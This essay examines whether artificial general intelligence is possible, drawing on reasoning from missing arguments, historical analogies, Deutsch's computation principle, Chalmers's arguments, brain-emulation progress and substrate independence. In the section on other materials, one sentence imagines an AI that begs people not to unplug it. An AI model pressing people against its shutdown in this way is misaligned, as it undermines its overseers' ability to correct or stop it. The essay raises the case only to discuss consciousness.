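In ordinary life, people often draw conclusions from a missing argument. Suppose a mathematics teacher recommends a pupil for a university mathematics course by writing only that he is punctual and dresses neatly. Both are good qualities, but the reference hurts his chances because the teacher must know whether he is good at mathematics and would surely have said so if he were.

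Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this on 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University. The students read a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle University and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They rated him again after reading a reference. In one group's reference, the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his final two years at school wrote that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same words from a tutor who met him once a term. The third group read the teacher's strong praise of his mathematical ability, followed by the remark about punctuality.

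The first group's ratings started at an average of 58.4, and the teacher's weak praise significantly lowered them. The same words from the tutor had no reliable effect. In the third group, the strong praise brought the average to 77.5, and the remark about punctuality then raised it slightly more. James was harmed by the silence about his ability from someone who would have known about it, not by the mention of punctuality itself.

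Harris and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. Silence lowers belief in a claim when it is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The researchers asked the students to estimate both probabilities, and the ratings predicted from those estimates correlated moderately (0.43) with the ratings the students gave. Of the 62 students given only weak praise of James, four gave estimates implying that silence should not count against him, and none of those four lowered their rating. That fits the theory, but four people are too few to prove much.

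*James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) gives a later and more general account, describing faint praise as an argument from ignorance, that is, from the absence of evidence. Philosophers have often called such arguments fallacious. "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad one, but it is sensible to conclude that a train does not stop at Oxford because Oxford is not on its timetable. The difference is how complete the source is. A timetable lists every stop, while nobody has a list of everything that does not exist.

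This explains why the same bad argument can count against one claim about AGI and not against another. When Fridman asked Huang about a system that could start and run a billion-dollar company, Huang described an imaginary app. He runs the company that supplies most of the industry's chips, so he would probably have known of a system that could do the job and been glad to name it. That he didn't name one is some evidence that nobody had built one by March 2026. It tells us almost nothing about whether anyone could build one in 2060, because he would have had no system to name whether or not one will be possible then.

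The effect should depend on what a listener expects from the speaker. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* with a game called the Stick Contest, which 723 people completed. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above or below five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may reveal one. One wins a reward if the judge decides "longer", and the other if the judge decides "shorter". Participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. Then they played the judge.

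Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. If we ignore how the stick was chosen, it is slight evidence that the average is above five. If this contestant always reveals the longest stick, however, the other four are at most six inches each. The five sticks then total at most 30 inches, and they would need to total more than 25 for the average to exceed five, which is possible but unlikely.

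After seeing weak evidence, the 485 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence rated the contestant's side at 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238, who did not expect this, averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign participants to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they paid attention. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people draw conclusions from what a persuader leaves out.

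People sometimes lower their belief without this justification. In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, reported five experiments on what they called the weak evidence effect. In one question, described in Brown University (2011), participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. They answered on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 100 (definite), according to *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*. Some participants also read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower answers than those who had not, although a separate group agreed that the credit made the outcome more likely.

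Another question was whether Republicans would win control of the House of Representatives in 2010. New Hampshire Public Radio reports that participants who learned that a Colorado newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race put the likelihood at 56.3 out of 100, while those who were told nothing put it at 64.8. In two of the experiments, participants could take a guaranteed $10 or gamble on getting $30 if the predicted outcome came true. Those who had seen weak supporting evidence were less willing to gamble.

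Fernbach and his colleagues prefer the explanation that people focus on the one cause in front of them and forget the others. Someone who has just read about the newspaper's endorsement wonders how much difference it can make, instead of thinking about the economy and the president's popularity as they otherwise would. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reports in its abstract that the second experiment ruled out the other explanation, that people take weak evidence as a sign that no stronger evidence exists. The Stick Contest does not contradict this. Barnett and colleagues say that both kinds of process could produce the effect, and a game between two rivals gives people much more reason to think about what a speaker is hiding.

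None of these experiments was about AGI, but both processes could affect people who hear the hype. A person who asks why a well-informed promoter gave no better argument may be reasoning well. Someone makes the mistake that Fernbach and his colleagues describe if they hear that "chatbots keep getting better, so AGI must be possible", find this unconvincing and forget to ask whether there are other reasons to believe AGI is possible.

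### Four historical comparisons

Critics and supporters of AGI both compare it with earlier ambitions. Alchemists, for example, tried for centuries to turn cheaper metals into gold. Many wrongly believed that all metals were mixtures of sulphur and mercury and that the right treatment could change the proportions. Which element an atom belongs to depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, 82 for lead and 79 for gold, and chemical reactions don't change that number. But in 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that thorium atoms turn into atoms of other elements on their own, and physicists later made gold in accelerators. The alchemists' goal was possible, even though their reasons for believing in it were bad and their method could never have worked.

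The arguments for perpetual motion were equally bad, but the goal was impossible. In the thirteenth century Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with hinged mallets that was supposed to keep turning by its own weight, and inventors produced variations for centuries. Finding the fault in one wheel did not rule out the next. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining such machines in 1775, and in the 1840s physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules them all out. The long record of failure was still some evidence, and Hermann von Helmholtz used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point for his 1847 work on the conservation of energy. But failure alone can mislead, as it did with the seventeen-sided polygon.

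Cold fusion shows what a failed search looks like. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode had produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and they attributed it to nuclear fusion. Ordinary fusion producing that much heat should also have released enough neutrons to endanger everyone in the room. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result. A Google-funded team tried again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect.

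The scientists who tried to reproduce cold fusion were competent and had a strong incentive to succeed, and the effect should have been easy to detect if it was as large as the two chemists had claimed. Their failure is good evidence against that claim, but not against fusion in general, which powers the sun. It doesn't rule out all fusion at room temperature either, since physicists can produce a little using short-lived particles called muons, although making the muons takes more energy than the fusion releases. The failure counts against a particular method, and it matters less the more broadly we describe the goal.

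The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. AI researchers had written programs that solved simple problems, and some of them took these as first steps towards general intelligence. Dreyfus replied that early successes, such as extracting mercury from what looked like dirt, had encouraged alchemists in the same way, and they had gone on trying to make gold for centuries. He was right that early success at easy tasks does not show that harder ones will follow, and right to doubt Simon's forecasts. But he said that nobody can transmute metals *on the chemical level*. If AI was like alchemy, its researchers had the wrong method, and another method might still achieve the goal. Dreyfus's separate objection, that human intelligence depends on having a body, does not rest on this comparison.

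These four examples are a poor basis for estimating how often badly argued ideas turn out to be possible, because writers choose such examples to support their point, already knowing the outcome. Enthusiasts list aeroplanes and space travel, sceptics list perpetual motion and cold fusion, and neither group lists the thousands of badly argued ideas that people forgot. Known outcomes are also biased towards possible ideas, because one working machine proves that something is possible, whereas proving that something is impossible usually takes a general law. A fair estimate would require collecting a large set of badly argued ideas before anyone knew which would work, and then waiting, perhaps for centuries. Transmutation alone is still enough to prove the more modest point that people can argue badly for something that is possible.

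### The same mistake in the other direction

Supporters of AGI make a corresponding mistake when they treat a sceptic's error as evidence that AGI is feasible. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT program, and some AI researchers were delighted. The game showed that a computer could beat Dreyfus at chess, but not that one could do everything else he could do.

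A more general version of this argument is that experts once called some other technology impossible and were wrong, so they must be wrong about AGI. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked the rocket engineer Robert Goddard on the grounds that a rocket in space would have nothing to push against. In fact a rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards, and the newspaper published a correction in 1969 while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. But a bad objection to a claim doesn't show that the claim is true, just as a bad argument for a claim doesn't show that it's false. A perpetual motion machine won't work even if someone rejects it for a foolish reason, such as how its inventor dresses.

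Sceptics' failure to make a good argument can be evidence under the same conditions as advocates' failure. *The failure of counterarguments argument*, a discussion of whether AI is dangerous, argues that experts' failure to find a good reply to an argument supports it only if they have considered it properly. Their failure counts for very little if they dismissed the argument with the first thought that came to mind. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a columnist's one-line joke about AGI, but they would learn more from decades of failed attempts by able philosophers and mathematicians to prove it impossible.

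The lack of a sound proof that AGI is impossible is stronger evidence for its feasibility if such a proof would be easy to find. If AGI is feasible, no sound proof exists, so the probability of finding none is 1. If AGI is not feasible, the probability that nobody would have found a proof by now might be 0.7. A reader who started with a 0.5 probability that AGI is feasible should then move up to about 0.59. If such proofs are very hard to find and the probability of having found none is 0.95, the reader should move only to about 0.51. Perpetual motion is a reason to prefer the smaller increase, since people pursued it for hundreds of years before anyone could state the law that forbids it.

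## Does physics allow a machine to do what a brain does?

The most careful case for AGI starts from the human brain as an existence proof, a real example showing that something is possible.

### The brain as an existence proof

The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. It is generally intelligent.
3. Physics does not reserve its abilities for things that were born.

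If all three are true, the laws of physics allow an artificial system with the same abilities.

A lot of evidence supports the first premise. Anaesthetics, strokes and alcohol change how people think by changing the brain, and biologists have found nothing in the brain that violates the laws governing other matter. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does part of the thinking can still reject this premise. The second is true by definition here, since AGI only has to match an educated adult. As for the third, the laws of physics concern properties like mass, charge and energy, and none of them depends on where an object came from. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory, and it was the same substance that animals make and excrete in their urine.

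The argument establishes that artificial general intelligence has the second grade of possibility, "allowed by physics". A working brain that biologists grew from stem cells would be one example. The argument does not establish that a digital computer could do what a brain does, that people could work out how to build such a system or pay for it, or that anything could be more intelligent than people.

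*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly long before people managed it. Leonardo da Vinci could be sure of this from watching birds, but he couldn't learn from them how to build an engine, and the first powered aeroplane flew about four centuries later.

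### From physics to computation

A more ambitious argument concludes that an ordinary computer could do what a brain does. It builds on the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in 1936. According to the thesis, Turing's universal machine can compute anything a person could work out by following step-by-step rules with pencil and paper. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "step-by-step rules" is an informal idea, but the many precise definitions mathematicians have tried all cover the same tasks.

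The Church-Turing thesis is about following rules, so it doesn't tell us whether a computer can imitate a physical system such as a brain or a thunderstorm. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle about physical systems in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). It holds that a universal computer operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and many people now call it the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

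Deutsch defines both phrases precisely. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable to anyone who can only prepare their inputs and measure their outputs. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must produce the same results with the same probabilities. A computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step and the rule for each change can be written down in full.

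Turing's machine fails this test in classical, or Newtonian, physics. A classical particle can be at any point along a line, and specifying most points exactly takes infinitely many decimal places. The machine's program and input are finite, so it can simulate the particle only approximately. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which can put its memory into combinations of states that no classical machine has. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly a system with a limited number of states that a measurement could tell apart.

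A quantum computer doesn't make any uncomputable function computable. An ordinary computer can simulate it to any chosen accuracy by multiplying large tables of numbers, although this may take exponentially longer. This completes the argument:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. If Deutsch's principle is true, a universal quantum computer can simulate every such system.
3. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer to any chosen accuracy, given enough time and memory.
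4. So an ordinary computer could, in principle, simulate a brain to any chosen accuracy.

The argument reaches the third grade, "computable", but not the fourth, because it puts no limit on the time or memory the simulation may need. The simulation can be approximate, because people can still reason despite the constant jostling of molecules in their brains and the chemical effects of a cup of coffee. Small errors would grow, so the simulated person would soon be thinking different thoughts from the original, but would still be thinking as people do. Two runs of a weather model drift apart in the same way, and both still produce realistic weather.

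The second step is the least certain. Deutsch proved that quantum theory is compatible with his principle, but he did not prove that nature obeys it. He wrote that this question "must remain open" until physicists better understand the states and dynamics of the universe. To support the principle, he cited a result from black hole physics that limits how many distinguishable states can fit inside a surface of a given area. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, about the size of a head, the limit is roughly *e* to the power of 10⁶⁸. That is finite, as the principle requires, though labelling a single state could take far more bits than the Earth has atoms.

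Deutsch also accepted that it is logically possible for a physical device to compute something that Turing's machine cannot. The general rules of quantum theory permit such processes, but nobody has found one in the brain or anywhere else. Deutsch compared his principle to the conservation of energy, which no single experiment can refute but which physicists would abandon if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

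Deutsch was more confident in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He wrote that "AGI must be possible" because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. The full version, as quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, adds that this was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s. The 1985 paper makes a weaker claim. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) also questions what the proof established, and suggests that Deutsch could have just pointed out that the brain already achieves general intelligence.

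In the same essay, Deutsch was certain that AGI was possible but also that nobody knew how to build it. He wrote that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought researchers lacked a philosophical account of how people create new explanations. A single idea might be enough, he argued, because humans can create explanations and apes can't, and the cause must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

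### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers used similar reasoning to argue that people will actually build such a machine. By "AI", Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. His first argument concerns emulation, which means running a copy of a brain's processes on another machine in enough detail to reproduce roughly how the person behaves:

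1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or a kidney do. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain could deny that the brain is a machine in this sense. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical changes what the brain does in a way that nobody could emulate. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

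Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose object to the second premise because they think no computer program can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer running a program. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that those processes are physical. If he is right, engineers might build a device that uses them too.

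The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise, arguing that an emulation might behave exactly like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. The definitions of AGI used here are also based only on behaviour.

The second premise still depends on much more than physics. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that computers can simulate microscopic processes as closely as we like, which shows at most that the task is computable. To conclude that people *will have* the capacity, he also relies on the steady progress of science, which he says has no apparent limit here. That extrapolation is reasonable over centuries, but it is weaker evidence than the existence of brains. In 2010, Chalmers said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

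His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that one planet would still observe that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded on most planets. Anyone who can ask the question must live where evolution succeeded, so the observation that it produced us seems to have a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether the task was easy or nearly impossible.

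How serious this is depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which there are more observers. Intelligence would then probably be easy to evolve, because observers would arise on far more planets if it were. Some philosophers object to drawing such a strong conclusion from the mere fact that one exists. Under the main rival view, the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. The likelihood ratio then stays at 1, so your existence doesn't help settle how easily intelligence evolves, and one has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

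Octopuses, crows, elephants and dolphins all developed fairly sophisticated thinking on separate branches of the evolutionary tree. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, however unlikely that was, but not that the ancestors of octopuses did. Their separate evolution therefore suggests that getting from the first simple nervous systems to quite clever animals was not extraordinarily hard. It is weaker evidence of how hard it was for those first nervous systems to arise, or to get from a crow's abilities to a person's, which only our lineage has done.

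The timing gives a further clue. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, and we only hear about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take much longer than an hour. In the successful attempts, each of these hard locks takes about the same time to open, and about that much time is left at the end. If there were many hard locks, very little time would be left.

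The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another billion. That timing is consistent with intelligent life having required a handful of evolutionary steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. A hundred such steps would typically have left only about 55 million years. By the same reasoning, at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But this method estimates only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Similarly, if someone manages to pick a series of locks before a deadline much shorter than ten hours, a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours.

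Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. They are more doubtful about rerunning evolution on a computer, which they estimate could need more computing power than another century of progress at the historical rate would supply. None of this affects the existence proof. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the brain would still show that physics allows it, though finding another way to produce it might be extremely hard.

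### Landgrebe and Smith's replies

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith believe that AGI is impossible because nobody can adequately model systems as complex as people. In their October paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they give three replies to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain. They call their position a strict version of materialism and don't claim that the mind is nonphysical.

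Landgrebe and Smith first reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They are right, and if it is false, the argument that a digital computer could simulate a brain loses its main support. This bears on whether a brain is computable, but not on whether physics allows an artificial one. They add that physicists have only incomplete models of nature, which work mainly in artificial or idealised settings. This point is weaker, because a process can follow computable laws even if nobody has worked them out. For example, nobody can predict where a falling leaf will land, but that is no reason to think its path is uncomputable. They say themselves that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

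The second reply is that a simulation needs equations and starting conditions. For a brain, this would mean specifying the forces among roughly 10²⁶ particles, the initial quantum state of all of them, and the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements. Copying a particular brain exactly would be even harder than this reply implies, because under quantum mechanics no measurement can reveal the complete unknown state of a single object.

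This is a very strong practical objection, but it applies to copying one person's brain particle by particle, which AGI doesn't require. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher, makes this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a response to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book. Human abilities cover a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport also argues that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that perfect modelling is impractical with present mathematics, because they haven't ruled out other kinds of model. A simulation might also leave out most of the particles. Engineers can simulate a bridge without tracking its atoms, and a neuron may also have a much simpler description, although nobody yet knows how simple.

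Their third reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would follow one possible course of events, and such a system's past behaviour is not a reliable guide to its future. This is true, but a living brain isn't a complete predictive model of its environment either. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is the ability people have to respond sensibly to new situations without preparation. An accurate simulation with suitable senses and a body, real or simulated, would respond in the same way, whether or not anyone could forecast what it would meet.

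Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating a brain could be possible in principle, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the models needed to do it. Van Rooij and colleagues take a similar position on machine learning. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is much broader, since it covers every method and all future time. The physics of simulation cannot settle that claim, so it depends on Landgrebe and Smith's separate argument about complex systems.

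### How far brain emulation has got

Neuroscientists have been trying to obtain such models for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

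An emulation needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, slice or shave it into extremely thin layers, photograph each with a powerful microscope and use software to trace the neurons from layer to layer. People then correct the software's mistakes. The first animal to be completely mapped was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A map of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

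In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and seven electron microscopes took a year to produce the images, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The largest comparable map of human tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

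Simulations built on the small maps reproduce some of what the animals do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models connected to simulated bodies reproduce specific behaviours, and that models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Each model neuron adds the signals it receives to a total that gradually leaks away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. An AGI would have to form memories. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the simulated fly can't, because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience.

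Much larger simulations exist, but they don't copy an individual brain. In November 2025 a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku presented a model of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* says that the team built it from databases of cell types and connections. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that their supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, matching the human cortex in size. Size alone does not make such a network think. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex says that simulations "of the size of a brain" are different from simulations of the brain, which nobody can yet make.

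The main obstacle is now measurement. A wiring map leaves out most of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, so modellers have to estimate these strengths or infer them from recordings of a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet recorded every individual signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Very few studies measure both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Researchers also still don't know which details, such as hormones or non-neuronal cells, an emulation can safely omit. Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about missing models and starting conditions is therefore a serious one even for a fly's brain.

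But mapping is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. For a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting the map alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, argues that newer methods could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The co-author once thought emulating a human brain was absurd, but now finds it plausible within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

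## Can the abilities of a brain be reproduced in other materials?

Emulating a brain on a computer would mean running its processes on silicon chips instead of living cells. People who expect this to work usually accept substrate independence, the view that a mental ability depends on how a system is organised and not on its substrate, the material it is made of.

One version of this view concerns abilities, such as whether something without neurons could plan a journey or learn French. The other concerns whether such a thing could have experiences. AGI requires only the abilities. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, separate the two when they imagine an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs people not to unplug it, but deny that it could be conscious.

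### Functionalism and multiple realisability

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the identity theory, which holds that a mental state such as pain is identical to a particular brain state. He proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". This view, called functionalism, counts any state as pain if it has the right causes, effects and relations to other states. Injury produces pain, which makes people wince and pull away and leaves them afraid of whatever hurt them.

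Putnam made the idea precise with a machine table, which gives the probability of each possible next state and action for every combination of inner state and sensory inputs. The table leaves open what the inner states consist of, and Putnam pointed out that they could even belong to an immaterial soul. If he was right, many different kinds of physical state can be the same kind of mental state. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes it as a premise of the most influential argument against the identity theory.

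Arithmetic is a simple example of a process that can be carried out in different materials. Suppose someone adds 17 and 25 on an abacus. Seven and five make twelve, so they leave two beads on the units wire and carry one to the tens wire, which then has four. A chip represents the same numbers in binary, as 10001 and 11001, and switches transistors on and off until they hold 101010, which is binary for 42. Wood and silicon both work, provided that the beads and transistors stay as they are until the next step.

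The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that solves a problem: the task it performs, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The abacus and the chip perform the same task but differ in procedure and parts. An AGI also has to match people at the level of the task.

The octopus is a harder case. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Yet an octopus may guard an injured arm, and some octopuses carry coconut shells across the seabed to hide in later. These behaviors might suggest that octopuses and people share pain and planning despite having very different brains.

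The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that this argument compares minds loosely and brains closely (cited in Cao, 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). In loose terms, an octopus and a person both plan, but their brains are also alike, since both consist of neurons that signal one another. A closer description shows differences in their planning as well as their brains. For example, a person can book a campsite for next August and explain why, but an octopus cannot.

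The octopus shows that brains with very different layouts can support similar abilities. But its brain is made of nerve cells like ours, so it is poor evidence that silicon, or anything else that isn't a brain, can support them.

### Does computation guarantee a choice of materials?

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suspect that philosophers find multiple realisability obvious because they think of the mind as a computer program, and a program such as a word processor can run on many machines. Polger and Shapiro question this reasoning.

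First, a brain may resemble a computer without being one. A stomach takes undigested food as input and produces digested food as output, but nobody thinks this makes it a computer. Second, "abstract" has two meanings. Turing's universal machine is abstract because it is a mathematical object, with an unlimited tape that no physical machine could have. A description can also be abstract because it leaves out details, but this doesn't mean the thing described could be made of another material. Calling water "the stuff that fills the oceans" does not make it "multiply realisable". Similarly, a neuroscientist can describe the brain's computations without mentioning chemistry, but the brain may still need the chemistry to perform them.

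Jerry Fodor, Putnam's former student, wrote about money in 1974. People can pay with shells, banknotes or cheques, so he thought a law of economics could hold whatever the money was made of. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. As Polger and Shapiro reply, this law depends on the material. If some silver coins have lost metal through wear or clipping, people spend those and keep the heavier ones.

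Another philosopher, Gualtiero Piccinini, defends the link between computation and multiple realisability. He argues that a computation is less tied to particular materials than a mousetrap, which can be made of many materials but must act on mice, because even a computation's inputs and outputs can be in any medium that varies in the right way. He thinks signals between neurons fit this description, because what matters is mainly how often the neurons fire. Polger and Shapiro answer that a medium still needs physical features that can vary in the right way, so one has to check which materials have them.

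This is a good objection to taking multiple realisability for granted, but it does not show that silicon is unsuitable. The argument is also about whether mental states like ours are brain states. Even if human pain is one particular process in the brain, a machine might solve problems by a different process.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of substrate independence, that any material will do, is false if taken literally. The philosopher Paul Thagard gives the example of a neural network built out of toilet paper, which would be far too slow and fragile to be useful. Putnam's machine tables suggest this strong form, as does the physicist Max Tegmark's slogan that matter doesn't matter. If it were true, any general-purpose computer could be an AGI with the right program.

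A more careful claim is that many materials can reproduce a brain's abilities if they support the right organisation at the right speed. Chalmers holds a version of this claim and extends it to conscious experience. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) calls Putnam's thesis "an important permission, but not an unlimited license", and argues that some abilities need specialised parts that engineers must build in before training begins. In *Position*, Park (2026) proposes such a part. Park compares the way language models learn to the slow formation of habits, and argues that AGI also needs a counterpart to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that can store an event after a single exposure. This is a requirement about organisation, which a chip could in principle meet. On this view, AGI on chips is possible if they can run the right organisation fast enough.

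The weakest claim is that only materials very like neurons can reproduce a brain's abilities. Cao comes close to claiming this about the complete organisation of a human mind, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds a related view about experience. If they are right, nobody could move a person's whole mind onto today's chips, but people could still grow an artificial brain from stem cells. Whether they could build an AGI from chips would depend on whether general intelligence requires the same organisation as a human mind.

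In a discussion of consciousness, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a material might be necessary. Under a direct constraint, the material itself matters, so nothing else would count even if it did exactly the same job. Under an indirect constraint, only the job matters, but only one material can do it. Only an indirect constraint makes sense for abilities, because a machine that translates Portuguese well has the ability to translate it, whatever the machine is made of. So anyone who thinks AGI requires neurons has to explain what neurons contribute to intelligence that nothing else could.

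### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A well-known thought experiment is meant to show that neurons contribute nothing of this kind. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980:

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so do you.
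3. The surgeon repeats this until you have no neurons left.
4. You can still do everything you could do at the start, with a brain made of chips.

Pylyshyn wrote that you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". Cuda (1985) made a similar argument using a crowd of tiny people, each with a device that can read and change a neuron's state.

Philosophers mostly use the experiment to ask whether your experience would fade during the operation. Ned Block objects that identical behaviour cannot settle this question without assuming the answer. His objection doesn't affect the argument about abilities, because someone who goes on planning and speaking as before has kept those abilities. If the first step is possible for every neuron, the conclusion about abilities follows.

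Thagard doubts that the first step is possible. He points out that chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, work at different speeds and need a different energy supply. Size is a practical problem for surgery but matters less to the argument, because the replacement could sit outside the skull and communicate by radio, as it does in one of Chalmers's versions. A more serious problem is that a neuron does much more than send electrical signals.

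### What neurons do besides firing

A chip could easily reproduce the simple model neurons in the fly simulation, which only add up signals and fire. But real neurons also release chemicals that spread slowly through the surrounding fluid and affect cells they aren't directly connected to. Tiny channels join some neurons and let molecules pass between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, also carries signals through brain tissue.

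Astrocytes, the cells that support neurons, also help to regulate the connections between them, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses. Cao argues that the brain's metabolism, the chemistry that keeps its cells alive, is inseparable from its processing of information. For example, ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also acts as a signal between them. A chip that completely replaced a neuron would have to detect all these substances, release them in the right places and amounts, and change its responses over time as the neuron would have done, which would make it almost a neuron itself.

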